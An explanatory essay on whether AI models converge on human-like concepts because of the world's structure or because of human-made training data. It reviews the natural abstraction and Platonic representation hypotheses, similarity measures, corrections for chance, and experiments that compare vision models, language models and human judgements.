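# Do AI models share human concepts because of the world or because of human-made training data?

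## Two explanations for why models resemble people

A neural network turns every input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a chess position, into a long list of numbers called a representation. Inputs that are alike in some respect tend to get similar representations, so a language model will usually place "dog" near "wolf" and far from "truck". Researchers began comparing representations across networks in the mid-2010s. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) recounts that they found different networks often represented the same concepts in similar, though far from identical, ways. Networks also group many things as people do, such as dogs with wolves. The convergence claim is the generalization that separately trained systems, or a system and people, come to represent the world in similar ways.

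There are two main explanations. One is that the world has a structure that any good learner will find. Dogs share anatomy, movement and ancestry with wolves but not with trucks, and a learner that ignored the difference would predict badly. The other is that the models learned their categories from people. The best-known models are trained on text that people wrote, labels that people attached and photographs that people took, and those people already had the concept of a dog. Human influence on training is therefore a confound, because it would produce the same resemblance and we cannot tell from the resemblance alone which explanation is right.

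### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The view that the world supplies the concepts has two well-known statements. One comes from research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) proposed that most of the high-level concepts people use are "natural". On this view, some parts of the physical world have effects on everything distant that fit into a short summary. A natural abstraction is a summary of this kind that a wide range of learners would find useful because of how the world is structured.

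In symbols, let X be all the detail of some object, Y anything far away from it, and f(X) a summary much smaller than X. The summary is good if P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)), meaning that someone who knows the summary learns nothing more about Y from the remaining detail. Wentworth's earlier essay *Alignment By Default* (2020) uses a tree as an example. Describing a heap of atoms as "a tree" leaves out the position of every molecule and the pattern of the bark. Almost none of that matters at a distance, because the random motion of the air between the tree and an observer obscures it. The information that remains is relevant to distant things, including other trees. A simulation that tracked every molecule would not need the summary. Real learners have far less capacity, and Wentworth argues that this is why many different kinds of network would end up with something like "tree" inside them.

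The hypothesis therefore makes a claim about the world (short summaries exist), one about learners (many kinds of them will find the same summaries) and one about people (they ordinarily use those summaries). The claim about people is explicit, and it could be false even if the other two are true, since people might happen to use other summaries. The hypothesis also doesn't imply that every human concept is natural. *Alignment By Default* is less certain about human values than about trees, because values are properties of an object (a human being) and not objects themselves. It gives a chance of about 70% that a broad class of predictive systems would come to represent human values simply. A later review, *Natural Abstractions*, separates the basic claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from one particular mathematical account of those abstractions, and criticises the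 progress of the research so far.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The other statement comes from machine learning. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claimed that neural networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In the hypothesis, images and text are the shadows. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align because "they're both shadows of the same world".

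Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures that would lead models to similar representations. Fewer representations work for a model that must do many tasks than for one that must do few. Larger models are more likely to reach the best available representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to find simple fits to their data, and this tendency strengthens as they grow, which further limits the representations they might learn.

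They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Take a learner that receives pairs of observations and has to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Such a learner does best when the inner product of two representations (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the two observations:

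PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a and b occur together with how often they would by chance. If dogs turn up in 10% of moments, leads in 10% and both together in 4%, the ratio is 0.04 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 4, and the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. For unrelated things, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. Suppose that every event in the world leaves exactly one image and one piece of text, and that different events always leave different ones. Images then occur together just as often as the events behind them, and so do texts. A learner that sees only images and a learner that sees only text will therefore arrive at the same table of similarities.

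The argument depends on that one-to-one assumption, but Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data violate it. For example, words cannot fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no photograph shows the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". The assumption also ignores human influence on the data. Writers choose which events to mention, and they write more about unusual events than ordinary ones. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) go further in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, arguing that much writing does not record observations of the world at all.

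The Platonic hypothesis claims less about people than the natural abstraction hypothesis does. Its core statement covers only networks, so it could hold for networks without holding for people. Huh and colleagues add that networks align with brains to a substantial degree, perhaps because brains and machines face the same problem of extracting structure from sights and sounds. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) formalizes this extension to brains by treating recorded brain activity as another projection of the same reality, alongside images and text. It predicts, for instance, that larger models should match brain data better.

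It can also be read in a weaker or a stronger sense. On the modest reading described in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations, while on the strong reading they recover the structure of reality itself. A language model's observations are generated most directly by people typing. A model could fit that process very well, and agree with every other model that did so, and the modest reading would be true even if none of them had recovered the structure of reality.

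### How the world reaches a model

The world can shape a model along two paths. On the indirect path, the world shapes human concepts, and people with those concepts make the data that shape the model. On the direct path, the world shapes the data without human concepts in between. Most training data carry both kinds of influence. Ramidi and Scharp describe two people looking at the same dog, one of whom photographs it while the other describes it in words. The description conveys the dog to a model only through the speaker's concepts. The photograph records light that bounced off the dog, so the shape of the ears in it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about dogs. But human concepts still influence the photograph, because a person chose to photograph the dog rather than the pavement beside it.

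The two explanations can both be true, because the text people write also reflects the world, though imperfectly. In an example that Ramidi and Scharp take from the philosopher Anders Søgaard, people who write about a hiking trip use words like "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together because mountains, trails and campsites occur together. A language model that learns this pattern from the text gets its concepts from people, but it has also learned something real about landscapes.

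For some concepts, only the indirect path is available. Ramidi and Scharp point out that the word for "dragon" is close to the words for "serpent" and "monster" in models of both English and Portuguese, and that pictures of dragons have similar neighbours. Since dragons don't exist, this agreement must come from stories and pictures that people made and copied from one another. Ramidi and Scharp use the case to argue against the Platonic hypothesis, though they accept that the shared structure is real. For the present question, it shows only that models can agree across languages, and even across images and text, about something that doesn't exist. It doesn't show how much of their agreement about real things, such as dogs, arises in the same way.

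For most concepts, then, the useful question is whether a learner would have arrived at the category directly from the world, without the human contribution. If so, the world explanation holds for that category in a strong sense. Otherwise, the model depends on people for the category, however accurate the category may be.

### Routes of human influence

To take the human contribution away, one has to know where it enters. People's choices reach a model by at least six routes.

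1. Text. The sentences a language model trains on already divide the world into nouns and verbs, as in the hiking example.
2. Labels and captions. Someone who writes "dog" under a picture has decided that the picture is about the dog, and that "dog" is a better word for it than "animal" or "spaniel".
3. Framing of photographs. A photographer usually stands at human eye level and focuses on one thing, which separates that thing from its background before any learning starts.
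4. Selection of data. The pictures in an encyclopedia show what its editors thought worth illustrating. Nobody uploads a random sample of the Earth's surface.
5. Input format. An ordinary colour photograph covers only wavelengths from about 380 to 780 nanometres, the band that human eyes detect, and common audio formats fit the range of human hearing.
6. Design of the task. Engineers train vision networks to outline objects, detect them and classify whole images, which are also jobs that evolution fitted the human visual system to do.

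The examples of framing and format come from Ramidi and Scharp, who argue that even data that look like a raw record are built around human senses. The example of task design comes from Huh and colleagues, who offer it as a reason why networks and brains should align. It can also support the explanation based on human influence. If the tasks narrow down the possible representations, and people chose the tasks, then the models may be converging on the best solution to human problems. Huh and colleagues also concede that researchers often set out to build systems that mimic human reasoning, which they call sociological bias, and that this could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

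Experimenters can close some of these routes more easily than others. Labels are the easiest to remove, because self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts or matches parts of its own input, does not need them. Training on images alone also removes text. Framing and selection are harder to remove, because they remain in any collection of photographs that people took for their own reasons. People also make some choices about format and task in any system they build, so "no human data" always means that only particular routes are closed.

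Comparing models trained on different datasets helps rule out the quirks of one dataset as the reason they agree, but it doesn't rule out human influence on the data. According to Quanta Magazine, stronger models trained on the same data might agree more simply because they are better at grasping that dataset's quirks, and agreement between models trained on different datasets, or different kinds of data, is better evidence for a shared world. But two collections of web photographs were both taken by people, and a collection of images and a collection of text both have human authors.

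People also choose the items used to compare models, which affects the score but not the models themselves. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley who thinks the Platonic hypothesis is wrong, told Quanta Magazine that the captioned Wikipedia pictures used in its main test contain very similar information in image and text by design. Most of what people encounter in the world is harder to translate between the two.

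### Three ways to measure resemblance

Researchers can't compare two networks number by number, because the seventh number in one has no relation to the seventh in the other. They use indirect measures instead, and their choice of measure affects what a result can show.

Nearest-neighbour alignment counts how often two models place the same items closest to a given item. Choose n items and a small number k. For each item, list the k items nearest to it in model A and the k nearest in model B, and divide the number of shared items by k. The average over all n items is the score, which runs from 0 to 1. As a toy case, suppose that each model places five items along a single line:

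- Model A: dog 0, wolf 1, cat 3, bus 10, truck 12
- Model B: dog 0, cat 1, bus 4, truck 6, wolf 9

Model A separates animals from vehicles. Model B seems to separate things found in towns from things found in the wild. With k = 2, the neighbours are as follows.

| Item | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared, divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf, cat | cat, bus | 0.5 |
| wolf | dog, cat | truck, bus | 0 |
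| cat | wolf, dog | dog, bus | 0.5 |
| bus | truck, cat | truck, cat | 1 |
| truck | bus, cat | bus, wolf | 0.5 |

The average is 2.5 / 5 = 0.5, which is no better than chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that two unrelated models will on average score k / (n − 1), which here is 2 / 4 = 0.5. The same score would mean much more with more items, because the chance level would be lower. When Huh and colleagues compared vision models with one another, they used k = 10 and batches of 1,000 images, for which the chance level is 10 / 999, or about 0.01.

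An encoding score measures how well a model's activity predicts a brain's activity. Researchers record brain activity while a person reads, listens or looks, feed the same material to a model, fit a linear function that predicts the recording from the model's activity, and test it on new inputs. Ramidi and Scharp describe an experiment of this type by Ariel Goldstein and colleagues, who used the language model GPT-2 and recordings from the inferior frontal gyrus, a part of the brain involved in language. Goldstein's team fitted the function on about 90% of the words and tested it on the remaining 10%, none of which had occurred in the fitting. The function predicted the brain's response to the new words, and GPT-2 did better than an older method that gives each word the same representation in every context. Testing on new words is essential because a model's activity consists of so many numbers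 that a linear function can fit almost any small set of recordings. Even with this test, a high score shows only that the brain's pattern can be recovered from the model's, not that the two are organised alike.

A linear probe tests for one concept chosen by the experimenter. The experimenter collects inputs with known answers, such as pictures with and without an animal, and trains a simple predictor that takes a weighted sum of the network's activity and returns yes or no. If the probe succeeds on new pictures, the network contains information about animals in an easily readable form. Probes are one way to check the observation in *Alignment By Default* that some networks represent "tree" by a single unit or a single direction in their activity. But a network may hold many other distinctions that are just as readable, and nobody trains probes for them because nobody has words for them.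 Probes can therefore find human concepts in a network, but they are poorly suited to measuring what share of its concepts are human.

### Shared architecture and chance

The measures bring in two further causes of apparent agreement, neither of which has to do with the world or with people.

Models may resemble one another because they share an architecture. Almost all current language models are transformers, a single family of network designs, and similar designs may produce similar patterns whatever the models learn. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) tested this in language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It measured similarity using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the whole table of similarities between items and has a maximum of 1. Untrained models scored 0.864 with one another but trained models scored only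 0.612, so training had made them less similar. The paper concludes that the remaining similarity reflects shared design and shared data statistics, and does not require a common model of reality. Shared training methods could also make models more alike. Ramidi and Scharp note that popular training objectives push representations into a standard shape, which may make separately trained models easier to map onto one another.

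The comparison with untrained models is a reason not to read too much into a high CKA. It weakens the claim about concepts less, because a network with random weights has no information about dogs and wolves and so cannot have grouped them for any reason to do with animals. Shared architecture also explains the resemblance between two transformers better than the resemblance between a transformer and a person.

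Chance is the other cause, and it also affects comparisons with people and brains. Gröger and colleagues identify two ways its effect grows with model size. For measures such as CKA, the score of two unrelated representations rises roughly with d / n, where d is how many numbers represent each item and n is how many items are compared, so wider networks look more alike. (Some of that 0.864 may be due to width unless the comparison of untrained models allowed for this.) Depth matters because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs and two 48-layer models give 2,304, so the highest accidental score will tend to be higher for the deeper models. This is a problem for the Platonic hypothesis because its main prediction is that larger models agree more, and chance could produce the same trend.

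Gröger and colleagues correct for chance agreement by shuffling. They keep one model's items in place, scramble the order of the other's so that dog is matched with truck and so on, and recompute the score many times. They count only the part of the true score that stands out from the scrambled ones. Where the reported figure is a best match over layers, they take the best match over layers in the scrambled data too. After this correction, the growing agreement on whole tables of similarities largely disappeared. Agreement on which items are neighbours survived, including between vision and language models, but agreement on how far apart the neighbours are did not. This leaves a narrower but fairly solid version of the convergence claim, that models tend to agree on which things go together. Shuffling doesn't correct for human influence, because patterns in captions written by people stand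 out from scrambled captions as clearly as any other real pattern.

### What a finding can show

A small calculation shows why the source of the training data matters so much. Take one category, such as "dog", and two competing hypotheses. The World hypothesis is that a capable learner would form this category without help from people's choices, and the People hypothesis is that it would not. Suppose someone considers them equally likely, with odds of 1 to 1, and then learns whether a certain model has the category. By Bayes' rule, the new odds of World to People are the old odds multiplied by the probability of that result under World divided by its probability under People. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

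| Model and result | Probability if World | Probability if People | New odds, World to People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-trained, category found | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 to 1 |
| Web-trained, category absent | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 to 1 |
| No human data, category found | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 to 1 |
| No human data, category absent | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 to 4 |

A model trained on the web would very probably have the category whichever statement is true, so finding it there doesn't change the odds between them. Finding it in a hundred more such models wouldn't change them either. Finding it in the model trained without human data moves the odds to 4 to 1, which gives World a probability of 80%. If the category is absent from that model, the odds become 1 to 4 and World falls to 20%. The figure of 0.8 assumes that the model was capable enough to learn the category and that its data contained the thing in question. A network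 that never encountered a dog will lack the category under both statements, so its absence there isn't evidence for either one.

Chance similarity weakens the evidence from a positive result but not from a negative one. Suppose the measure finds a human-like category in half of the cases where there is none. The probability of a positive result is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 under World and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 under People, so a positive result moves the odds only to 3 to 2. A negative result has probability 0.1 under World and 0.4 under People, so it still moves the odds to 1 to 4.

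Two positive results from models without human data would give 16 to 1 if they were independent. Results from two networks with the same design and training method are not fully independent, so the second should count for less.

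## Image models and language models trained on the captioned web

The best-known evidence for the convergence claim comes from models trained on web data, which would probably have human-like categories whichever explanation is right. Huh and colleagues compared image networks with text networks. Several of the image networks had learned without captions or labels, and the text networks had learned without images. If both kinds still group the same things together, the agreement must come from something outside the networks. It could come from the things themselves or from the people who photographed and wrote about them.

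### The original comparison

The test needs items that both kinds of network can process, so Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest pictures in the vision model and the ten nearest captions in the language model, and measured how many of these neighbours belonged to the same picture-caption pairs. They reported the best match over all pairs of layers.

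The vision models differed in how much human annotation they were trained on. Some learned to predict the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people sorted into categories. MAE learned to fill in hidden patches of a picture, and DINOv2 learned to match different crops of the same photograph, both without labels. CLIP learned to match images with their captions, and Huh and colleagues also tested versions of CLIP with further training on ImageNet labels. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Huh and colleagues rated them by how few bits they needed to encode each byte of a sample of web text, since a model that predicts text better can encode it in fewer bits.

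Better language models agreed more with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also agreed more with the language models. But the score reached only 0.16, meaning that about 1.6 of the ten neighbours were the same on average. The score expected by chance is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or real disagreement.

CLIP matched language more closely than the other vision models did, but the match weakened after further training on labels. Captions and labels both come from people, so human influence doesn't always bring a vision model closer to language. Training on a label such as "spaniel" may teach a network to ignore much of what a caption would include.

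Huh and colleagues attribute the trend to the three pressures described earlier: the need to handle many tasks, the greater capacity of large models and deep networks' tendency to find simple fits. None of these pressures depends on where the data's structure came from, so they would also draw networks towards human categories that people had put into the data. Besides the bias towards human-like systems, Huh and colleagues concede that some designs succeed because they suit the available computer chips, which could make models alike for reasons unrelated to the world.

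They argued for the task explanation without testing it. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small networks and varied how many training examples and how many tasks each pair shared. They also made a set of images that combined shapes, digits and colours. Both networks in a pair saw the same images, but one might learn to name the shape and the other the digit, or both might learn to name everything. In nearly all the models and datasets, the networks' representations were more similar when they shared more data or more tasks, and similarity rose most when both increased together.

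The experiment with shapes and digits changed only the labels and kept the images the same, so it isolates one human contribution, though only in small networks and only for images. The finding about shared training data also matters for large models, because many of them train on overlapping material. Li and colleagues note that GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi all used parts of Common Crawl, a huge copy of the public web.

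### What people put into both sides

When a photographer centres a picture on a dog, two crops of it will probably both contain part of the dog, so representing dogs helps a network that is learning to match crops. In pictures taken at random moments, the crops would more often share only a pavement or a hedge. Caption writers add to this emphasis by mentioning the dog and saying little about the hedge.

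This could explain why the groups the networks share are ones people care about. It could also explain the trend with model quality, because a better language model is a better model of what people write about, and people tend to photograph the same things. The trend would appear whether the models were converging on the world or on human interests.

But human selection can't explain all of the agreement. Photographers didn't make dogs look alike, and DINOv2 was trained without captions showing which photographs belonged together. It had to find regularities in the pixels, and those regularities had to match the way people use words, at least roughly. If the things people call dogs had looked no more like one another than like trucks, choosing to photograph them would not have produced a visual group. The world therefore contributes something to the agreement, but it is uncertain whether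 the same groups would stand out in pictures that nobody composed.

People also influence the test items. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) found that vision and language models agreed more on images that people preferred in forced choices, and on captions that scored high on an automatic estimate of human preference. A simple explanation is that people prefer images and captions that match each other well, and well-matched pairs share more information. A less simple one is that the agreement depends on material suited to human taste.

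### Chance and the size of the pool

Gröger and colleagues re-ran the comparison on the same 1,024 items with 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model. For each pair, they found a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. They set that threshold to zero and rescaled the rest so that perfect agreement remained 1. If the threshold were 0.02, for example, a raw score of 0.16 would become (0.16 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02), or about 0.14.

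The correction lowered the correlation between CKA scores, which compare whole tables of similarities, and the quality of the language model from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour alignment, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern with video models, although smaller video models limited the agreement however good the language model was.

The EPFL researchers call the surviving claim, that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since two networks with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours. According to *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), an article from their university, they discussed the findings with the MIT group before publication and found the response "very constructive".

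Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), who include Efros, the critic quoted earlier, argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among 1,024 pictures from an encyclopedia, there may be only one other car, so both models will pick it as a car's nearest neighbour. In a much larger pool, the models might make different but sensible choices, with the vision model picking a car in the same pose and the language model picking a caption about the same make of car.

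To test this, Koepke and colleagues kept the original items as queries and searched for neighbours in pools of up to 15 million. Agreement between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 on the ten nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 on the single nearest. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools, so crowding alone doesn't explain the fall. When the comparison always used the nearest 1% of the pool, agreement between images and text stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so both the original study and the Aristotelian one had measured agreement at this coarse level.

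A score of 0.008 in the largest pool is still about 12,000 times what chance would give. Koepke and colleagues reply that a high multiple of chance shows partial agreement, whereas two identical representations would agree at every level of detail. This is a serious objection to the claim that the models are reaching one representation, but a less serious one to the claim that they share concepts, because sorting dogs from churches requires only coarse agreement. However, human selection could most easily have produced agreement at this coarse level, and Koepke and colleagues call such agreement "expected from overlapping internet data".

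They also checked whether the trend with model quality had continued. They fitted a straight line to the older of 55 language models and used it to predict the agreement of the newer ones. When they measured quality by four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line's predictions were less accurate than guessing the newer models' average every time. The trend partly continued when they measured quality by text prediction or by HellaSwag, a test of common sense. So whether the trend has stopped depends partly on how quality is measured.

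### How far better captions help

A language model can't represent the parts of a picture that a caption leaves out. Huh and colleagues tested this limit by having a language model shorten very detailed captions to various lengths. Agreement between the image and language models was higher with more detailed captions. They suggested that, when the two inputs differ in content, the information they share sets an upper limit on agreement.

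Koepke and colleagues tested whether more detailed captions would close the gap. They used Google's Gemini model to write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. Agreement improved with caption length but leveled off between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that correlates how two models rank the distances between all pairs of items, vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. On CKA, a measure dominated by a few broad distinctions, they reached 83–92%.

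Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Some of their figures fit this conclusion less well. Within single ImageNet classes, agreement on the ranking was 77–85% of the level between vision models. Between class averages, it was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Agreement was weakest when the ranking mixed comparisons within and between classes.

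Pairs of vision models share a type of input and often share training images, and Li and colleagues found that overlapping data makes networks more alike. Some of the gap in similarity between these pairs and image-language pairs may therefore reflect shared data rather than a difference between images and text.

Another difficulty is that a picture can have many good captions and a caption can fit many pictures. When Koepke and colleagues added captions for each picture, or pictures for each caption, the score fell even though they counted any item from the same source as a match. They treat this as a weakness of the measure, which can't distinguish real disagreement from a difference in how densely the two collections are filled.

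Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) partly defend the original trend in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, on several collections of captioned images. They measured quality with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The table shows the correlation between quality and agreement at the best-matching layers.

| Captions | Correlation |
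|---|---|
| Wikipedia: short and noisy | 0.46 |
| CC3M: short and machine-written | 0.26 |
| DOCCI: long, detailed and written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, cut to about 10% of their length | 0.59 |

Most of the trend remained when the DOCCI captions were shortened, so length alone can't explain it. Herbst and colleagues conclude that captions must be clean and describe enough of what is visible. With only 21 models, though, the difference between 0.46 and 0.66 is uncertain. The trend also appeared with ARC, a test of science questions, but not with a test of school mathematics. That makes sense if the shared structure consists of knowledge about things that can be photographed.

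Herbst and colleagues also found that the agreement appears mainly in the later layers and that about 100 dimensions contain most of it, although the language models have between 1,536 and 5,120. On the better captions, separately trained vision and language models scored just above 0.3, which was higher than the agreement between CLIP's own image and text representations but well below the roughly 0.5 for two models of the same kind. These tests again used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so the objection about coarse agreement still applies.

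A Wikipedia caption often gives a name or a date that nobody could see in the picture. The writers of DOCCI captions described what was visible, which left them less freedom to choose what to mention. Agreement between the models increased with these better descriptions, whereas it should have fallen if that freedom were its main source. Writers' omissions therefore seem to hide agreement more than create it. But the descriptions still used human words, and people still chose what to photograph.

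### Shared attributes

These results leave a puzzle: why would networks agree on neighbours and disagree on distances? Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose that each network represents a thing as a weighted sum of its attributes. In slightly simplified notation,

f(X) = A × (Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + noise

Here Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes X has, and it is the same for every network. M(X) contains the weight a particular network gives each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A contains the directions the network uses for the attributes.

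Suppose that a dog is an animal, furry and a pet, that a wolf is an animal, furry and wild, and that a truck has none of these attributes. Let each attribute have its own direction at right angles to the others. In a network that weights all attributes equally, the similarity of dog and wolf, with both scaled to length 1, is 2/3 (0.67). In a network that gives "animal" three times the weight of the rest, their similarity is 10/11 (0.91). Dog and truck have a similarity of 0 in both. The wolf is the dog's nearest neighbour in both networks, but it is closer in the second.

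Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea with sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They used 30 sets of representations of photographs and captions from COCO, a standard dataset. The sparse features usually matched across models more closely than the original representations did, especially between images and text. MAE's original representations had matched those of other models unusually poorly, but its sparse features closed most of the gap. MAE seems to have contained much of the shared structure, arranged differently.

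They offer this as an alternative to the explanation based on pointwise mutual information, the measure of how often things occur together. They object that the table of co-occurrences may differ between images and text, and that a representation with a few thousand numbers may not be able to reproduce a table for billions of items. They also doubt that the formula applies to language models, since researchers derived it for networks that learn by telling matching pairs from random ones.

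The attribute account doesn't explain where the attributes come from. Dogs would be furry without people, but "pet" describes an arrangement that people made. One of the experiments does show that people influence how clearly the models agree. Language models and other text models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The pattern fitted an error inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have half the error. People decide how often to write a word, so their interests affect which concepts the networks learn well enough to share.

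### Agreement from shared pairs

Balestriero and LeCun make the strongest case for the Platonic hypothesis in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026). A JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) is a network that learns to give similar representations to the two members of a pair. A second part of its training objective stops it from giving everything the same representation.

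Their main theorem concerns an idealised world in which each scene has its own image and its own text. Write z for a scene, g(z) for its image or text, and f for the trained network. If the image pairs and the text pairs link the same scenes equally often, and the best solution is unique up to a rotation, then

f(g(z)) = Q h(z)

where h is one representation of the world, common to both networks, and Q is a rotation that may differ between them. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged. The proof is short. Replacing each scene with its image or its text only gives it a new name, so the two networks are solving the same problem and find the same solution.

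A small example shows what the theorem depends on. Suppose there are four equally common scenes: a dog, a wolf, a bus and a truck. For each scene, 50% of training pairs match it with another view of itself, 40% match dog with wolf or bus with truck, and 5% match it with each of the other two scenes. The network must give each scene one number, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across scenes, and keep the average squared difference within pairs as small as possible. The best solution gives dog and wolf +1 and bus and truck −1, or the reverse. Only 10% of pairs then contain two different numbers, each with a squared difference of 4, so the average is 0.4. Grouping dog with bus and wolf with truck would raise the average to 1.8.

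Now suppose that people mostly photograph and describe town scenes together, so that the 40% links join dog with bus and wolf with truck. Both networks would then separate town from wilderness, and they would still agree perfectly. The theorem guarantees agreement when the pairs are the same, whether the world or people determined them.

Balestriero and LeCun also explain why language models' representations only partly match those of vision models. A language model in effect learns from pairs, each made up of the beginning of a document and its continuation. Both parts share the writer's choice of words as well as the subject, so part of the model's representation encodes wording, which has no counterpart in an image. Two descriptions of one scene by different people would share only the scene. The image crops that DINOv2 matches have a similar problem, because they share a viewpoint and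 lighting.

To test this, they trained a text network with 109 million parameters on descriptions of 940 million web images, treating two descriptions of the same scene as a pair. It scored 0.184 against DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia items. Qwen2.5-72B, the best language model they evaluated, has about 660 times as many parameters and scored 0.154. Next-word training on the same texts reached only 0.111 after 900 million samples, while training on pairs reached 0.109 after 21.6 million, so the improvement came from the pairing.

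The result weakens the idea that scale brings models together. People are still part of the explanation, though, because two captions form a pair only when they describe a photograph someone took. The text network never receives the photograph, but the pairing gives it information about which captions describe the same picture. An ordinary language model isn't given this information. The score also comes from the small pool, where it reflects only coarse agreement.

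Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, they find that no linear map fully aligns existing vision and language representations. They trace this misalignment to the data, so they expect it to persist at any scale. They also find that systems combining vision and language fail less often when their components are better aligned. Their position is partly compatible with that of Balestriero and LeCun, who prove full agreement only when the pairs match and each observation identifies its scene, and who acknowledge that a caption covers only part of a photograph.

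### Separating the world from human authorship

None of the comparisons between images and text varied the amount of human influence on training while keeping the depicted world the same. The re-tests changed the correction for chance, the size of the pool, the captions and the training pairs. They show much more accurately how much the models agree, but coarse agreement is expected whether shared concepts come from the world or from human-made data. *Reality and Practice* (2026) points out that even the original theory predicts convergence only on a statistic of the process that generates the data, which for web data includes photographers and writers.

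A more direct test would keep the language models and test items fixed and change only how the vision model's training pictures were taken. One vision model could be trained on photographs that people composed, and another on pictures that cameras took automatically in the same places. Both sets would need to contain the same objects in similar numbers, since a model trained on few pictures of dogs will represent dogs badly for reasons unrelated to composition. If both vision models agreed equally well with the language models, composition would not be necessary for the agreement. If the second agreed much less, the photographers' framing would account for part of the first model's agreement.

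An experiment that compares a vision model with a language model can show that the vision model reaches human categories without a particular kind of help, such as captions. But because the language model learned from human text, the experiment can't show two learners reaching those categories without people. To show that, researchers would have to replace the text with another physical measurement of the same objects, as some have done with telescope data.

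## Language models that reproduce human judgements of objects and colours

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested models on 1,854 everyday objects, using questions that psychologists ask people. They concluded that the models' concepts share fundamental features with people's but are not identical to them. The models had learned from human writing, and one of them also received human definitions of the test objects, so "naturally" in the title does not mean that the concepts came from the world alone.

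### The odd-one-out task

The objects come from THINGS, a database of names and photographs of living and non-living things. A participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. There are about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so researchers use only a sample. The human data consist of about 4.7 million choices that 12,340 people made online, looking at photographs.

Du and colleagues gave two models the same triplets. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs of the objects. ChatGPT-3.5, which accepted only text, received each object's name and a definition from WordNet (a dictionary-like database of English), Google or Wikipedia.

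They then summarised each system's choices with a method called SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding). Every object gets a list of weights, x, none of which is negative, and the similarity of two objects is the inner product of their lists. The probability that object k is the odd one out among i, j and k is

P(k is odd) = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ · xₖ) + exp(xⱼ · xₖ)]

The fitting procedure searches for weights that make the recorded choices probable, and a penalty pushes most weights towards zero. The dimensions have no preset meanings, so people name each one afterwards by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it.

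For example, suppose the three objects are a strawberry, a banana and a fire engine. The strawberry and the banana each have a weight of 1 on "food", and the strawberry and the fire engine each have a weight of 1.2 on "red". The inner products are 1 for the two fruits, 1.44 for the two red objects and 0 for the banana and the fire engine. The banana is then the most likely odd one out, at 53%, followed by the fire engine at 34%. Without the "red" dimension, the fire engine becomes the most likely choice, at 58%.

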